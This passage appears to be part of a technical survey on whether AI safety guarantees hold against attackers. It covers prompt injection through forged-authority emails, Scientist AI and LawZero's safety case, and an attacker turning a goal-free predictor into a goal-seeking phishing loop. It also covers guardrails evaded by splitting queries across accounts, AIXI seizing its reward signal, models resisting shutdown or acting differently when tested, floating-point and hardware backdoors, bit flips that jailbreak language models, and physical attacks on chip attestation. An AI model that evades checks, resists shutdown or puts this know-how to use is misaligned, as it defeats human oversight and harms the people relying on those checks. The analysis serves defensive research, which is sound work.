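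Two commercial-style filters did no better than guessing at telling emails with a false claim of authority from similar, neutral ones. In one comparison, training a model to resist injections made it more likely to send replies the user hadn't asked for. When the user had only asked for a summary, Llama 3.3 replied to about half of the emails, and a version with the extra training replied to more than 85%.

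These experiments are evidence against detectors and against relying on a model's judgement, but not against CaMeL. The assistants tested read the emails directly and had a tool for sending. If a user asks CaMeL for a summary, the planner writes a program with no sending step, and a forged permission in an email can't add one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian fairly object that isolation makes agents less useful, but that is not an objection to its security.

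Beurer-Kellner and colleagues partly agree. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which useful agents can. They propose agents built for particular applications, with deliberate limits. In the theorem's terms, a narrow agent sets $p$ to zero for every action outside its job. It will block some legitimate requests, but its designer knows in advance which ones, and a person can handle them.

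How well restricting an agent to a narrow task works depends on the job. A chatbot that directs customers to the right settings page loses little by being unable to do anything else, but an assistant meant to run someone's affairs while they are away would no longer be able to do most of its job. For this broader kind of assistant, CaMeL and its successors can limit the damage from an injection, but they can't detect whether an email is true. A company could also connect many narrow agents to cover the range of a general one, though Peters-Gill and colleagues' result suggests that the guarantees could fail where the agents connect.

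One of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, which involved no attacker, lets us compare telling an agent its limits with building them in. A colleague's message asked the agent to do an internal task that its user had authorised and to send an email to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases. When the user had said that such emails needed approval, the rate fell to 12%, and for two other models it fell to zero. An email tool that accepted only internal addresses would have made the rate zero for all three, but the user would have had to email outsiders personally.

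## Does an AI without goals of its own stay safe in an attacker's hands?

An email tool that accepts only internal addresses limits what a model can do if it tries to do the wrong thing. Some researchers would rather build a model that has no goals and only answers questions. They argue that such a model has no reason to deceive people or resist shutdown.

### Tools, oracles and Scientist AI

*Tool AI* is a common name for a system that has no goals and works only when a person uses it, such as a route planner. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. Nick Bostrom and others were studying oracles by 2012, and much of their work was about how to contain a superintelligence that might have goals. Such an oracle could still influence the world through the people who act on its answers.

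Even an oracle with no interest in an outcome can affect it. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and worried depositors withdraw their money until the bank does fail. If it had forecast that the bank would survive, they would have left their money there. Either forecast would have come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a kind of oracle called *Scientist AI*. The paper divides agency into intelligence, goals and *affordances*, the actions open to a system. A system counts as having goals if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities.

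The design has two components. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* answers questions by averaging over those theories. For a question $X$, a possible answer $Y$ and data $D$, it estimates

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D).$$

A theory's weight, $P(T\mid D)$, depends on how well the theory fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit of length halves its starting weight. Suppose two theories fit a drug trial equally well, but one is a bit longer than the other. The chance of serious harm is 2% under the shorter theory and 60% under the longer one. Their weights are two thirds and one third, so the weighted average is about 21%. A conventionally trained network might converge on the shorter theory and output 2%.

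Bengio and colleagues expect this preference for short theories to make hidden agendas less likely too, because ten extra bits of instructions would cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. The inference machine also starts afresh with every question, so it has no memory in which to keep a plan.

The design is supposed to remove deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. The proposal traces these harms to goals that today's models acquire when developers train them to imitate people or earn rewards. A system without goals would not do these things of its own accord, so it would be inherently safe, but only from this one hazard. Bengio and colleagues say that further measures are needed against misuse, such as by users who want to design a bioweapon or tailor propaganda to an election.

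### The formal safety case

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop honest AI (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*). In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio listed intentional misuse among the dangers that LawZero's research should make less likely.

LawZero's formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), followed in mid-2026 and concentrates on one component, the predictor. Before training, software separates claims from facts in a step called *contextualisation*. If a web page says that a bridge is safe, the training data record that this author wrote so, and the predictor has to work out separately whether the bridge is safe. The predictor can then learn from what people write without learning to imitate them.

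Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Finally, a *guardrail* outside the predictor withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

Training involves chance, so it could still produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of the harm above a set limit even behind the guardrail. To bound that chance, Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most that training can multiply that share. Then

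$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\,R.$$

The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that a limit $C$ exists. The bound is useful only if both numbers are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

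The argument for a small $C$ is that training gets no signal pointing towards these rare predictors, but an attacker can supply one. Suppose $R$ is one in a billion and ordinary training multiplies it by at most 1,000, so the bound is one in a million. If an attacker retrains the predictor to call dangerous actions harmless, the training selects for those rare predictors. $C$ can then reach a billion, and the bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing. The safety case excludes this attacker because it requires consequence-invariant training and data that nobody has selected with hostile intent.

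The theorem is about predictors that underestimate harm, but an attacker may not need one. Someone who wants to make a poison is better off with an honest, accurate predictor, and greater accuracy makes it more dangerous in their hands. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other, which is plausible for hidden goals but not for this kind of misuse. LawZero acknowledges that the case does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The paper itself also leaves out hostile questions, prompt injection and groups of interacting predictors.

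Bengio and colleagues expect contextualisation to give some protection against prompt injection. If a document contains "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives a record that somebody wrote those words rather than an instruction to follow. This resembles the labels in FIDES and has the same weakness. An attacker can bypass the distinction between claims and facts by getting a false claim recorded as an observed fact, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the contextualisation software remain possible.

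### A goal in the surrounding software

LawZero is itself working on agents built around the predictor. In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, that his approach to safe superintelligence rests on a non-agentic predictor as its foundation. An attacker could build an agent on the same foundation and leave out the precautions. The argument that this is possible has four premises:

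1. The predictor estimates accurately how likely an outcome is after a given action.
2. The attacker can ask it about any outcome and any action.
3. The attacker's software can compare the answers, carry out the action with the highest estimate, and include the result in the next question.
4. A system that keeps choosing actions because they make a certain outcome more likely is pursuing that outcome.

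It follows that the whole system has a goal even though the predictor has none. Write $G$ for the outcome the attacker wants, $h_t$ for what has happened so far and $Q$ for the predictor's estimate. At each step the software chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;Q(G\mid h_t,a),$$

the action that makes $G$ most likely.

For example, a criminal's program could query the predictor for the probability that an employee reveals a password ($G$) after receiving each of three candidate emails. If the predictor returns 2%, 9% and 31%, the program sends the third email, adds the employee's reply to the history and queries the predictor about the next message. The goal is in the line of code that picks the email with the highest probability, so the same predictor would help to protect the password if someone replaced $G$ with its opposite.

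The first premise describes what LawZero is trying to achieve, so every improvement also helps an attacker. The third premise requires only ordinary software. The attacker's program keeps a record, so it doesn't help that the predictor forgets each question. The attacker also decides how to phrase the questions, and so can ignore Bengio and colleagues' suggestion to ask about an imaginary world in which the AI's answers have no effect.

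The loop of code fits the proposal's own definition of goal-directedness, which supports the fourth premise even if the loop doesn't really want anything. The employee loses the password either way. The loop may also develop the dangerous tendencies that the predictor lacks. If a defender is about to shut the program down, an action that prevents the shutdown makes $G$ more likely, so the program may choose it. According to the 2025 proposal, such risks could return when people ask the system for plans of action.

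Bengio and colleagues accept the main argument. They say that a user could use this kind of loop to turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. They defend against this by making the second premise false: the guardrail is meant to reject dangerous questions and answers.

A guardrail that checks each answer separately can miss harm that builds up over many answers. It measures harm in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that the harm occurs. Suppose it blocks any answer that raises the log-odds by 0.1 or more, and an attacker obtains 50 answers that each raise them by 0.09. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 4.5, which multiplies the odds by 90 and raises a 0.1% chance of harm to about 8%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and treat a limit on the total as a separate assumption. The guardrail can take earlier questions into account, but an attacker who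 spreads the 50 questions over 50 accounts may hide the connection between them.

| What the attacker controls | Remaining protection |
|---|---|
| Documents that the predictor reads | Contextualisation and the guardrail |
| The questions, and the software that acts on the answers | The guardrail, if the operator runs it before releasing an answer |
| A copy of the predictor and all the software around it | None that the attacker can't remove |

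The guardrail is a form of active safety. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio pointed out that bad actors with access to a model can delete the code that contains its safety conditions.

### The question nobody asked

A goal-free AI can also cause a disaster when its user means well. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (johnswentworth, 2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a man asking GPT-N, a future language model, to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. He never asked whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. GPT-N would have told him that they could if asked, but by the time anyone finds out, nobody can take the plans back.

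Wentworth concludes that tool AI, like a table saw, is only as safe as the person using it. That is usually acceptable with a table saw because the danger is obvious. But powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people, where they are least likely to know which dangers to ask about. He therefore thinks an AI must check the safety of its own answers or lose most of its value.

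Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that "nothing is inherently safe", because someone may always have overlooked a danger. He gave the example of a knife, which is a tool but which nobody would give to a baby. He took the case for tool AI to be the narrower claim that a tool doesn't optimise for anything, so it doesn't optimise against people, which would avoid one class of risks. He was not sure that even this argument works.

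Wentworth answered that it matters who has to avoid the mistake, because designers who deal with a danger take the risk once, while leaving it to users means someone takes the risk at every use. His example was an aircraft with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, placed side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever.

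Shah thought Wentworth's conclusion was too strong. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for centuries as people came to understand dangerous technologies, and saw no reason why they couldn't keep falling towards zero. The total risk depends heavily on how fast the rate falls. If users have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one within 30 years is 96%. If the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that one ever happens is about 19%.

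But accident rates fall because people want to avoid accidents. An attacker wants the bomb, so he will ask the question that the man in the garage forgot, and GPT-N will answer it truthfully. Another commenter, Abram Demski, suggested that an AI should help only once it believes that the user understands the consequences. That might have saved the well-meaning inventor, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who understands the consequences.

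Wentworth's scenario shows that an AI's answers can be dangerous to use even if the AI wants nothing, but it doesn't show that removing goals is pointless. Shah's reply shows that "safe" is too much to ask of any tool, and that a safety claim for tool AI has to specify which risk tool AI removes. Neither shows that a goal-free AI is safe from misuse, and Shah doesn't claim that it is.

Scientist AI's guardrail partly meets Wentworth's demand, because it checks for harm even if the user doesn't ask about it. Its designers still have to specify the harm in advance, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose the right harm.

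The forum post *Safe AIs through engineering principles* recommends limiting what AIs can do instead. It compares this to building reactors in which enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion can never come together. One reply objected that such AIs would be less useful, and Wentworth agrees that it is easy to design a safe AI that can't do anything impressive. But limiting an AI's abilities protects people from an attacker better than leaving out goals does, because the attacker can add a goal in one line of code but may need a research programme to add an ability.

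### The system as its own attacker

Removing an AI's goals matters most when the AI itself would be the attacker. A goal-directed system may look for a way around any safeguard that keeps it from its goal. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models have already resisted shutdown or behaved differently when they detected a test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the earliest writers on the risks of superintelligent AI. His wiki article *AI safety mindset* (last updated in 2017) urges designers to learn from computer security. People with a *security mindset* ask how a design could fail before they ask how it could work. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the agent's makers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward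 by seizing control of the signal. In doing so, AIXI would be following its formula, which selects whatever actions bring the most reward.

Yudkowsky uses logic to explain why security is harder than ordinary engineering. A bridge builder has to solve

$$\exists d:\ d \text{ stands up},$$

which means finding one design $d$ that works. A security engineer has to solve

$$\exists d\ \forall a:\ d \text{ withstands } a,$$

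which means finding a design that withstands every attack $a$ the adversary can think of. Surviving all the attacks so far does not prove that a design will survive the next one. If an AI has goals that conflict with its makers', the attacks it can think of belong on that list too.

He illustrates this with a program that guards a dangerous action with a 20-character password. Its builder proves that it never acts without the password and can only reply "Yep" or "Nope". The builder also inspects every transistor on the chip and puts the computer in a fortress. But the program checks the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker can therefore time the replies to find the password one character at a time. If the password contains only lowercase letters, there are about $2\times10^{28}$ possibilities,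 but the attacker needs to time at most $20\times26=520$ different guesses, repeating each to average out network delays. The proof is correct but doesn't cover timing, which the seL4 proofs also leave out.

People can make such attacks expensive even for governments. Yudkowsky doubts that they could do the same against an adversary far more intelligent than they are, or that they would know if they had succeeded. Unlike security engineers, who can't choose their adversaries, AI designers can try not to create one. His rule is that a design should never depend on defeating the AI it contains. The main safeguard should be that the AI doesn't want to hurt anyone, with containment as a backup at best.

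To check whether a design follows the rule, he proposes the *Omni Test*: would the AI hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything? If it would, its makers have built the wrong AI, even if it is too weak to do harm now. He compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug however unlikely the alignment, because the software isn't supposed to crash at all.

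A predictor that prefers no outcome passes the Omni Test, because even with unlimited power it would have nothing to pursue. This is the strongest argument for the design, since it removes the AI itself from the threat model. An AI acting as an attacker would see every question and could work against its safeguards without having to break in. But a particular trained predictor passes only if training has not left it with a hidden goal, and the bound $C\,R$ is only as reliable as the estimates of $C$ and $R$.

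The criminal's email program fails the Omni Test even if its predictor passes, and the criminal has no interest in passing it. Yudkowsky's rule can help a developer avoid building an adversary, but someone else can still build one from the developer's components. Other people would then face an opponent with the predictor's intelligence and the criminal's goal. Whether that happens depends on who can use the predictor without its guardrail, which in turn depends on the security of the computers that run it and the files that hold its weights.

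## Does a guarantee hold on a computer the attacker can tamper with?

Computers get some simple sums wrong. Double precision, the standard 64-bit number format, has no number between $2^{53}$ and $2^{53}+2$, so adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives $2^{53}$ again. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Neural networks consist mainly of long sums, and the order in which a computer adds the terms depends on its processor, its software and how many inputs it handles at once. Two computers that both work as designed can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network. The difference is usually harmless, but an attacker can build a network in which it is large. A proof about a network normally assumes exact arithmetic,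 so it does not account for this difference.

### Networks that detect their computer

Suppose a bank buys a neural network that reads the handwritten digits on cheques. Before using it, the bank runs a *robustness verifier*, a program that tries to prove that small changes to an image, such as a few smudged pixels, can't change the digit the network reads. A verifier is *sound* if everything it certifies is true.

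Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that "true" can mean two things here. Let $D$ be the set of slightly changed versions of an image, and $f(x)$ the margin by which the right digit beats its closest rival in exact arithmetic. A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its certificate guarantees that

$$\text{for every } x\in D:\quad f(x)\ge 0.$$

Now let $r_e(x)$ be the set of margins that a computer in environment $e$ can actually produce. It is a set because some computers add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. *Practical soundness* requires that

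$$\text{for every } x\in D \text{ and every } z\in r_e(x):\quad z\ge 0.$$

Szász and colleagues prove that the first property does not imply the second, and they built networks that exploit this. Each contains a small detector, which is a sum like the one above. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision (the 32-bit format) and 1 in double precision. The detector's result determines whether the rest of the network reads digits normally or misreads them. Accuracy was 98.11% in the harmless environment and 0.11% in the other. The images were the same in both cases, so the bank can't find this backdoor by looking for suspicious cheques.

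Three other networks detect the order in which the computer adds numbers. The researchers ran them in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, an ordinary processor or a graphics processor (GPU), and one or ten images at a time. The first network misread digits in five of the eight environments, the second in one and the third in none. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, the first network was almost always wrong when it received one image at a time and almost always right when it received ten. A bank that tested it on batches of ten but processed cheques one at a time would not discover the problem until the network was in use.

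The researchers then gave the networks to eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations, using 100 test images.

| Network | What makes it misread digits | Configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A number format that the verifier does not use | 0 of 10 |
| Order1 | Many different orders of addition | 10 of 10 |
| Order2 | Fewer orders, one of which occurred in the tests | 4 of 10 |
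| Order3 | Very few orders, none of which occurred in the tests | 0 of 10 |

The detector in Order3 adds 512 ones, then a huge number $\omega$ ($2^{53}$ for double precision), and then subtracts $\omega$. Many verifiers keep a lower and an upper bound on each sum and widen them to allow for rounding. In the order given, the ones have already added up to 512 when $\omega$ is added, so both bounds end at 512. A computer that starts with $\omega$ loses every 1 that follows to rounding and ends with 0, outside the bounds. If a computer added the first 513 terms in a random order, it would get 0 only when $\omega$ came first or second, about once in 257 runs. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the exact sum is also 512.

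Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes against Order2 to luck, since those verifiers happened to use wider bounds or a different order of addition. The failures against Order3 are less alarming in practice, because nobody has seen that network misbehave on a real system, unless an attacker can change the bank's software and so could choose the order.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing the chip can be enough to change a model's output. The researchers first added 0.0001 ten thousand times on two Nvidia GPUs, as part of a matrix calculation. The result was 0.99999994 on the A100 and 0.99999905 on the newer H100. They then altered image classifiers so that one chosen picture received different labels on different GPUs. This worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of GPUs, except on one type of network where two of the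 configurations gave identical results. The median altered classifier kept 99.8% of its original performance.

This backdoor is much narrower than the ones by Szász and colleagues, because the attacker has to choose the pictures in advance and the method did not work reliably with more than four. It is also easy to remove, since one step of further training on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working. Changing the batch size did not reliably disable them, and switching to mixed precision, which does part of the calculation in a shorter number format, left between 10% and 25% working. However, further training produces a different network, so the bank would have to verify it again.

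### When the network is honest

Both studies assume that the attacker supplied the network. An attacker who can only choose the images has a harder task, which Jia and Rinard had tried earlier in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They trained ordinary, robust networks and used a *complete* verifier, which is meant to settle every case rather than sometimes return "unknown". They darkened each image until the verifier only just certified it, then searched the permitted changes for an image that the real software misclassified.

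The test used 32 images from each of two datasets, all certified by the verifier. Each image was run on five implementations of the network, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from one implementation that used a faster but less accurate method of calculation, which introduced larger rounding errors.

A criminal could hardly use this attack against the bank, because it depends on differences of less than a millionth in a pixel's brightness, and a scanner usually records only 256 levels. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that has been formally proved correct and calculates in exact fractions. On three normally trained networks, it issued false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. Murray's search found no false certificates for ordinary images and realistic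 changes.

The result was different when Murray assumed that the attacker controls the weights. The altered network adds a large number to its intermediate results and subtracts it again later. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. But near one million, single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can erase smaller differences before the subtraction. The altered digit reader was still right 98.33% of the time, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Two other networks altered in the same way received at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

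A real-arithmetic certifier can't distinguish the honest network from the altered one, because the two are almost the same in exact arithmetic. Murray concludes that the certificates for the honest networks hold in practice only because those networks have tiny rounding errors, an assumption the certifier never checks. An attacker who supplies the weights can make that assumption false.

### What the remedies cost

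It is tempting to verify a slightly stronger claim than the one needed, for instance by proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and promising it for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because an attacker who designs the network can make its rounding errors much larger than the safety margin. They discuss three better remedies:

- *Exact arithmetic.* The verifier and the network would both have to use it. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that runs networks exactly, and nobody had studied how slow the verification would be.
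- *Directed rounding.* The verifier rounds every bound in the cautious direction. This is more practical, but it depends on how the software does its sums, so a faster algorithm or a less precise chip can make the certificate invalid.
- *Quantisation.* The network uses only coarse steps, so that its results can be rounded back to the right answer. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is below 0.005, a computed 3.141 must mean 3.14. Researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks.

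Szász and colleagues suggest that the verifier follow the computer's order of addition, precision and rounding. That works if the order is fixed and the verifier knows it. If the order varies, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Szász and colleagues suspect this problem is NP-hard, which would mean no method is fast for every large sum. They did not build a practically sound verifier.

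Murray avoids the search by allowing for the worst rounding error in any order. The method starts with the margin $m$ by which the network prefers its answer for the original image. It subtracts the most that a permitted change could reduce the margin, then an allowance $R$ for rounding in both the original and the changed image. The certificate requires

$$m-L\varepsilon-R>0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the permitted change and $L$ is the most that the margin can move per unit of change. If $m$ is 2, $L$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the certifier can tolerate rounding errors of up to 0.5. On the altered networks, $R$ is so large that the certifier refuses every image.

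The drawback is that some true claims lose their certificates. On five of the six networks that Murray tested, the share of certified images fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, which classifies small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Measuring the rounding errors in double precision before deployment raised it to 32.95%.

Some assumptions about the computer remain. Murray's written theory covers any order of addition, but the machine-checked proof covers only one, and the certifier is an unverified Python program. Murray ran the networks with simple, single-threaded software because TensorFlow, a common alternative, turns the smallest numbers into zero, which the main proof does not allow. The method does not yet cover calculations that combine several operations in one step or routines that chip makers write for their hardware, and it certified nothing with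 16-bit numbers. Large language models usually run in 16-bit or shorter formats with these optimisations, so certificates of this kind are still far from covering them.

Rounding is less of a problem for guaranteed safe AI, where the verifier checks the proposed action instead of the network. The verifier at the hypothetical waterworks performs only one multiplication, which it could do in exact fractions.

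### A single wrong bit

All of these attacks work on a computer that does what its makers intended. Other attacks cause errors in the computer itself, and a few errors can ruin a model. Suppose a model stores a weight of 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Changing the last bit makes it 0.504. Changing the most significant bit of the exponent makes it about $1.7\times10^{38}$, and a single weight of that size can swamp everything else the model calculates. In an 8-bit integer format, changing one bit moves a weight by at most 128 of the 256 steps, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

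Researchers keep lowering the number of bits an attacker needs to flip. *SBFA* (2025) reports that earlier attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of 8-bit language models by flipping about 3 to 10 bits, and that its own method needs only one. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) also claims that one bit is enough. Making a model do something specific can take more flips. *PrisonBreak* (2024) reported that fewer than 25 could make language models answer requests they had been trained to refuse.

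A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits. If 1,000 of them are critical, a random fault has a one in 128 million chance of hitting one, which most operators can ignore. But an attacker looks for the critical bits first and then targets them. Anyone can study an open-weight model's weights on their own computer, and *Invisible Hands* (2025) claims that an attacker can steer a model even without knowing its weights.

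An attacker who has found a critical bit still has to change it in someone else's computer. The usual remote method is *Rowhammer*, in which intensive use of one row of memory disturbs the electric charges that store bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine, and the critical bit has to be stored in a memory cell that happens to be vulnerable to this disturbance. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to show that the method can work on a GPU. On one Nvidia GPU model, flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from about 80% to 0.1%.

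If the bank rents part of a GPU in the cloud, the attacker could therefore be another customer. Renting the whole machine prevents this. *Error-correcting memory*, which stores extra bits to detect and repair faults, also stops the flips that the Toronto group produced. Nvidia advised customers to switch it on, and in the group's tests this slowed AI models by up to 10%. Older research on ordinary server memory found that error correction makes Rowhammer much harder but doesn't always stop it. An administrator of the machine doesn't need Rowhammer and can overwrite the weights directly.

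Rowhammer also makes it harder to classify attackers by their level of access. An attacker who can only run a program on a machine is supposed to be kept out of other programs' memory, and seL4's proofs guarantee this as long as the hardware matches seL4's model of it. Rowhammer lets the program violate that assumption using only memory accesses it is allowed to make.

An agent can be attacked in more places than a single model can. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which describes itself as the first study of such attacks, identifies two ways to attack multi-stage agents. CaMeL's guarantee would still hold if the quarantined model's weights were damaged, but a flipped bit in the planner or the interpreter, both part of the trusted base, could break it.

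An operator can check the weights for changes by regularly calculating a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the weights does, and comparing it with the original. The model may run with altered weights until the next check. The check is also a program on the same computer, so an attacker who controls the computer can make it report a match when the weights have changed.

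### Asking the chip what it runs

*Trusted execution* tries to solve this problem by moving trust from the computer's owner to the processor's maker. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts that area's memory. The cloud company's administrators and operating system can stop the program inside, but aren't supposed to be able to read or change it. Intel's versions are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

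The bank also needs to know that its program is really running in such an area. For this it uses *remote attestation*:

1. The bank sends a new random number $n$, so that nobody can answer with an old reply.
2. The processor calculates the hash $H(P)$ of the program $P$ that it has loaded. If the weights are part of $P$, the hash covers them too.
3. It signs $H(P)$ and $n$ with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
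4. The bank checks the signature and compares $H(P)$ with the hash $h$ that it expects.

The bank therefore accepts the computer if

$$\text{the signature on }(H(P),n)\text{ is valid}\quad\text{and}\quad H(P)=h.$$

Attestation confirms which program was loaded, but not whether the program is safe. If the bank had bought the Order2 network, attestation would confirm only that the computer was running Order2. Attestation could still help with the rounding problem, because a verifier that has certified a network for a particular processor and software library could require the computer to prove that it uses them.

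The trusted base includes the processor, its built-in software and the manufacturer's handling of keys. The guarantee also assumes that the building keeps attackers away from the hardware. Intel and AMD say that their protection doesn't extend to an attacker who connects equipment to the wires between the processor and its memory. One reason is that strong memory protection adds a lot of overhead. Intel's first version of SGX could detect when someone replaced encrypted data with an older copy, but it covered only a small part of the memory. The later server version covers far more memory but leaves out that check. It also encrypts the same data at the same address identically each time, so someone watching the wires can tell when data repeats.

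In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use this exclusion. All three place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the memory and the rest of the computer.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory on Intel, and false attestation on AMD |
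| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Theft of a key used for attestation |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Theft of keys used for attestation |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and groups at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed the other two attacks. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks are outside their threat models. They are right, and their conditional guarantees remain true because the attacks take the computer out of $E$. But the research showed that this is easier than many people thought, since they had assumed that tapping modern memory takes a well-funded laboratory.

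*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) claims provable safety against an AI of "infinite intelligence", but its scope excludes hardware-based attacks unless software carries them out.

A stolen attestation key is worse than access to one machine's memory. With the key, an attacker can sign any hash, so the attacker's computer meets both conditions in the bank's check whatever it is running. The physical attack has to succeed only once, because the attacker can then send false attestations anywhere over the internet. If the bank accepts any genuine processor, one stolen key is enough to deceive it, even if thousands of other processors are intact. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody notices the theft. A safer rule is to accept only processors known to be in a particular guarded building, but this makes the guards part of the trusted base again.

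TEE.fail also affects AI chips that it doesn't attack directly. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have their memory inside the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to fit an interposer. But their protected mode works together with a protected area on an ordinary Intel or AMD processor. The researchers reported that they could use keys from that processor to make a customer believe that an AI model was running under protection when it wasn't.

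How much this matters depends on who owns the computer. If the bank rents from a large cloud company, an attacker has to get a device into a guarded server hall and leave with the results. The bank may reasonably accept that risk. Some proposals for AI governance would use attestation to check what a company or a foreign government does with its own chips. In these cases, the attacker is the owner, who has the chip in their building for years and controls the guards. The manufacturers' exclusion therefore applies to the attacker that the scheme is meant to stop.

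### Chips that react to being opened

If the attacker has the chip, the remaining option is to protect it physically. *Tamper-evident* hardware shows afterwards that someone has opened it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. *Tamper-responding* hardware detects tampering and responds, usually by erasing its secret keys. Without those keys, the chip can no longer pass attestation or decrypt a model that requires them.

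Banks have used tamper-responding devices for decades. IBM's secure coprocessors carry out cryptographic operations inside an enclosure with sensors that detect drilling, unusual temperatures and irregular voltage. At its highest level, FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, requires devices to detect and respond to tampering. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a similar design for AI chips, called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. A separate secure processor would check that the AI chip is used according to agreed rules, and a tamper-responding enclosure would surround both. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking hardware would need the same kind of protection.

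Tamper evidence is useful only if someone checks for it. Suppose a company owns 10,000 sealed chips and secretly opens 100. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one broken seal. That is a good deterrent against modifying many chips to train a forbidden model. But if the company opens just one chip to steal its attestation key, the inspector has a 3% chance of finding it.

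A tamper-responding chip erases its keys when it detects tampering, without waiting for an inspector. It needs power to do this, even in a warehouse or on a ship, so it usually has a battery, and it should also erase its keys when the battery runs low. An attacker can try to bypass the sensors, or to make the erasure fail by working very fast or at a very low temperature. The designers can test the chip against attacks they know about, but they have no proof that it will resist every tool a government laboratory might invent.

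False alarms are another limit. If one chip in 1,000 erases its keys by mistake each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips loses 100 a year. At $30,000 each, that costs $3 million a year unless the manufacturer can restore them. Less sensitive sensors would reduce this loss but make tampering easier, and a procedure for restoring keys would give attackers a person to bribe or deceive.

AI chips are also harder to enclose than IBM's devices. A large one can give off 700 watts of heat, as much as a small electric heater, which the cooling system has to carry out through the enclosure. Technicians regularly replace faulty parts, and fast cables connect each chip to thousands of others. The sensors have to cover every opening for coolant, repairs or data. Nobody has yet shown publicly that such an enclosure can withstand a capable attacker at the scale of a modern data centre.

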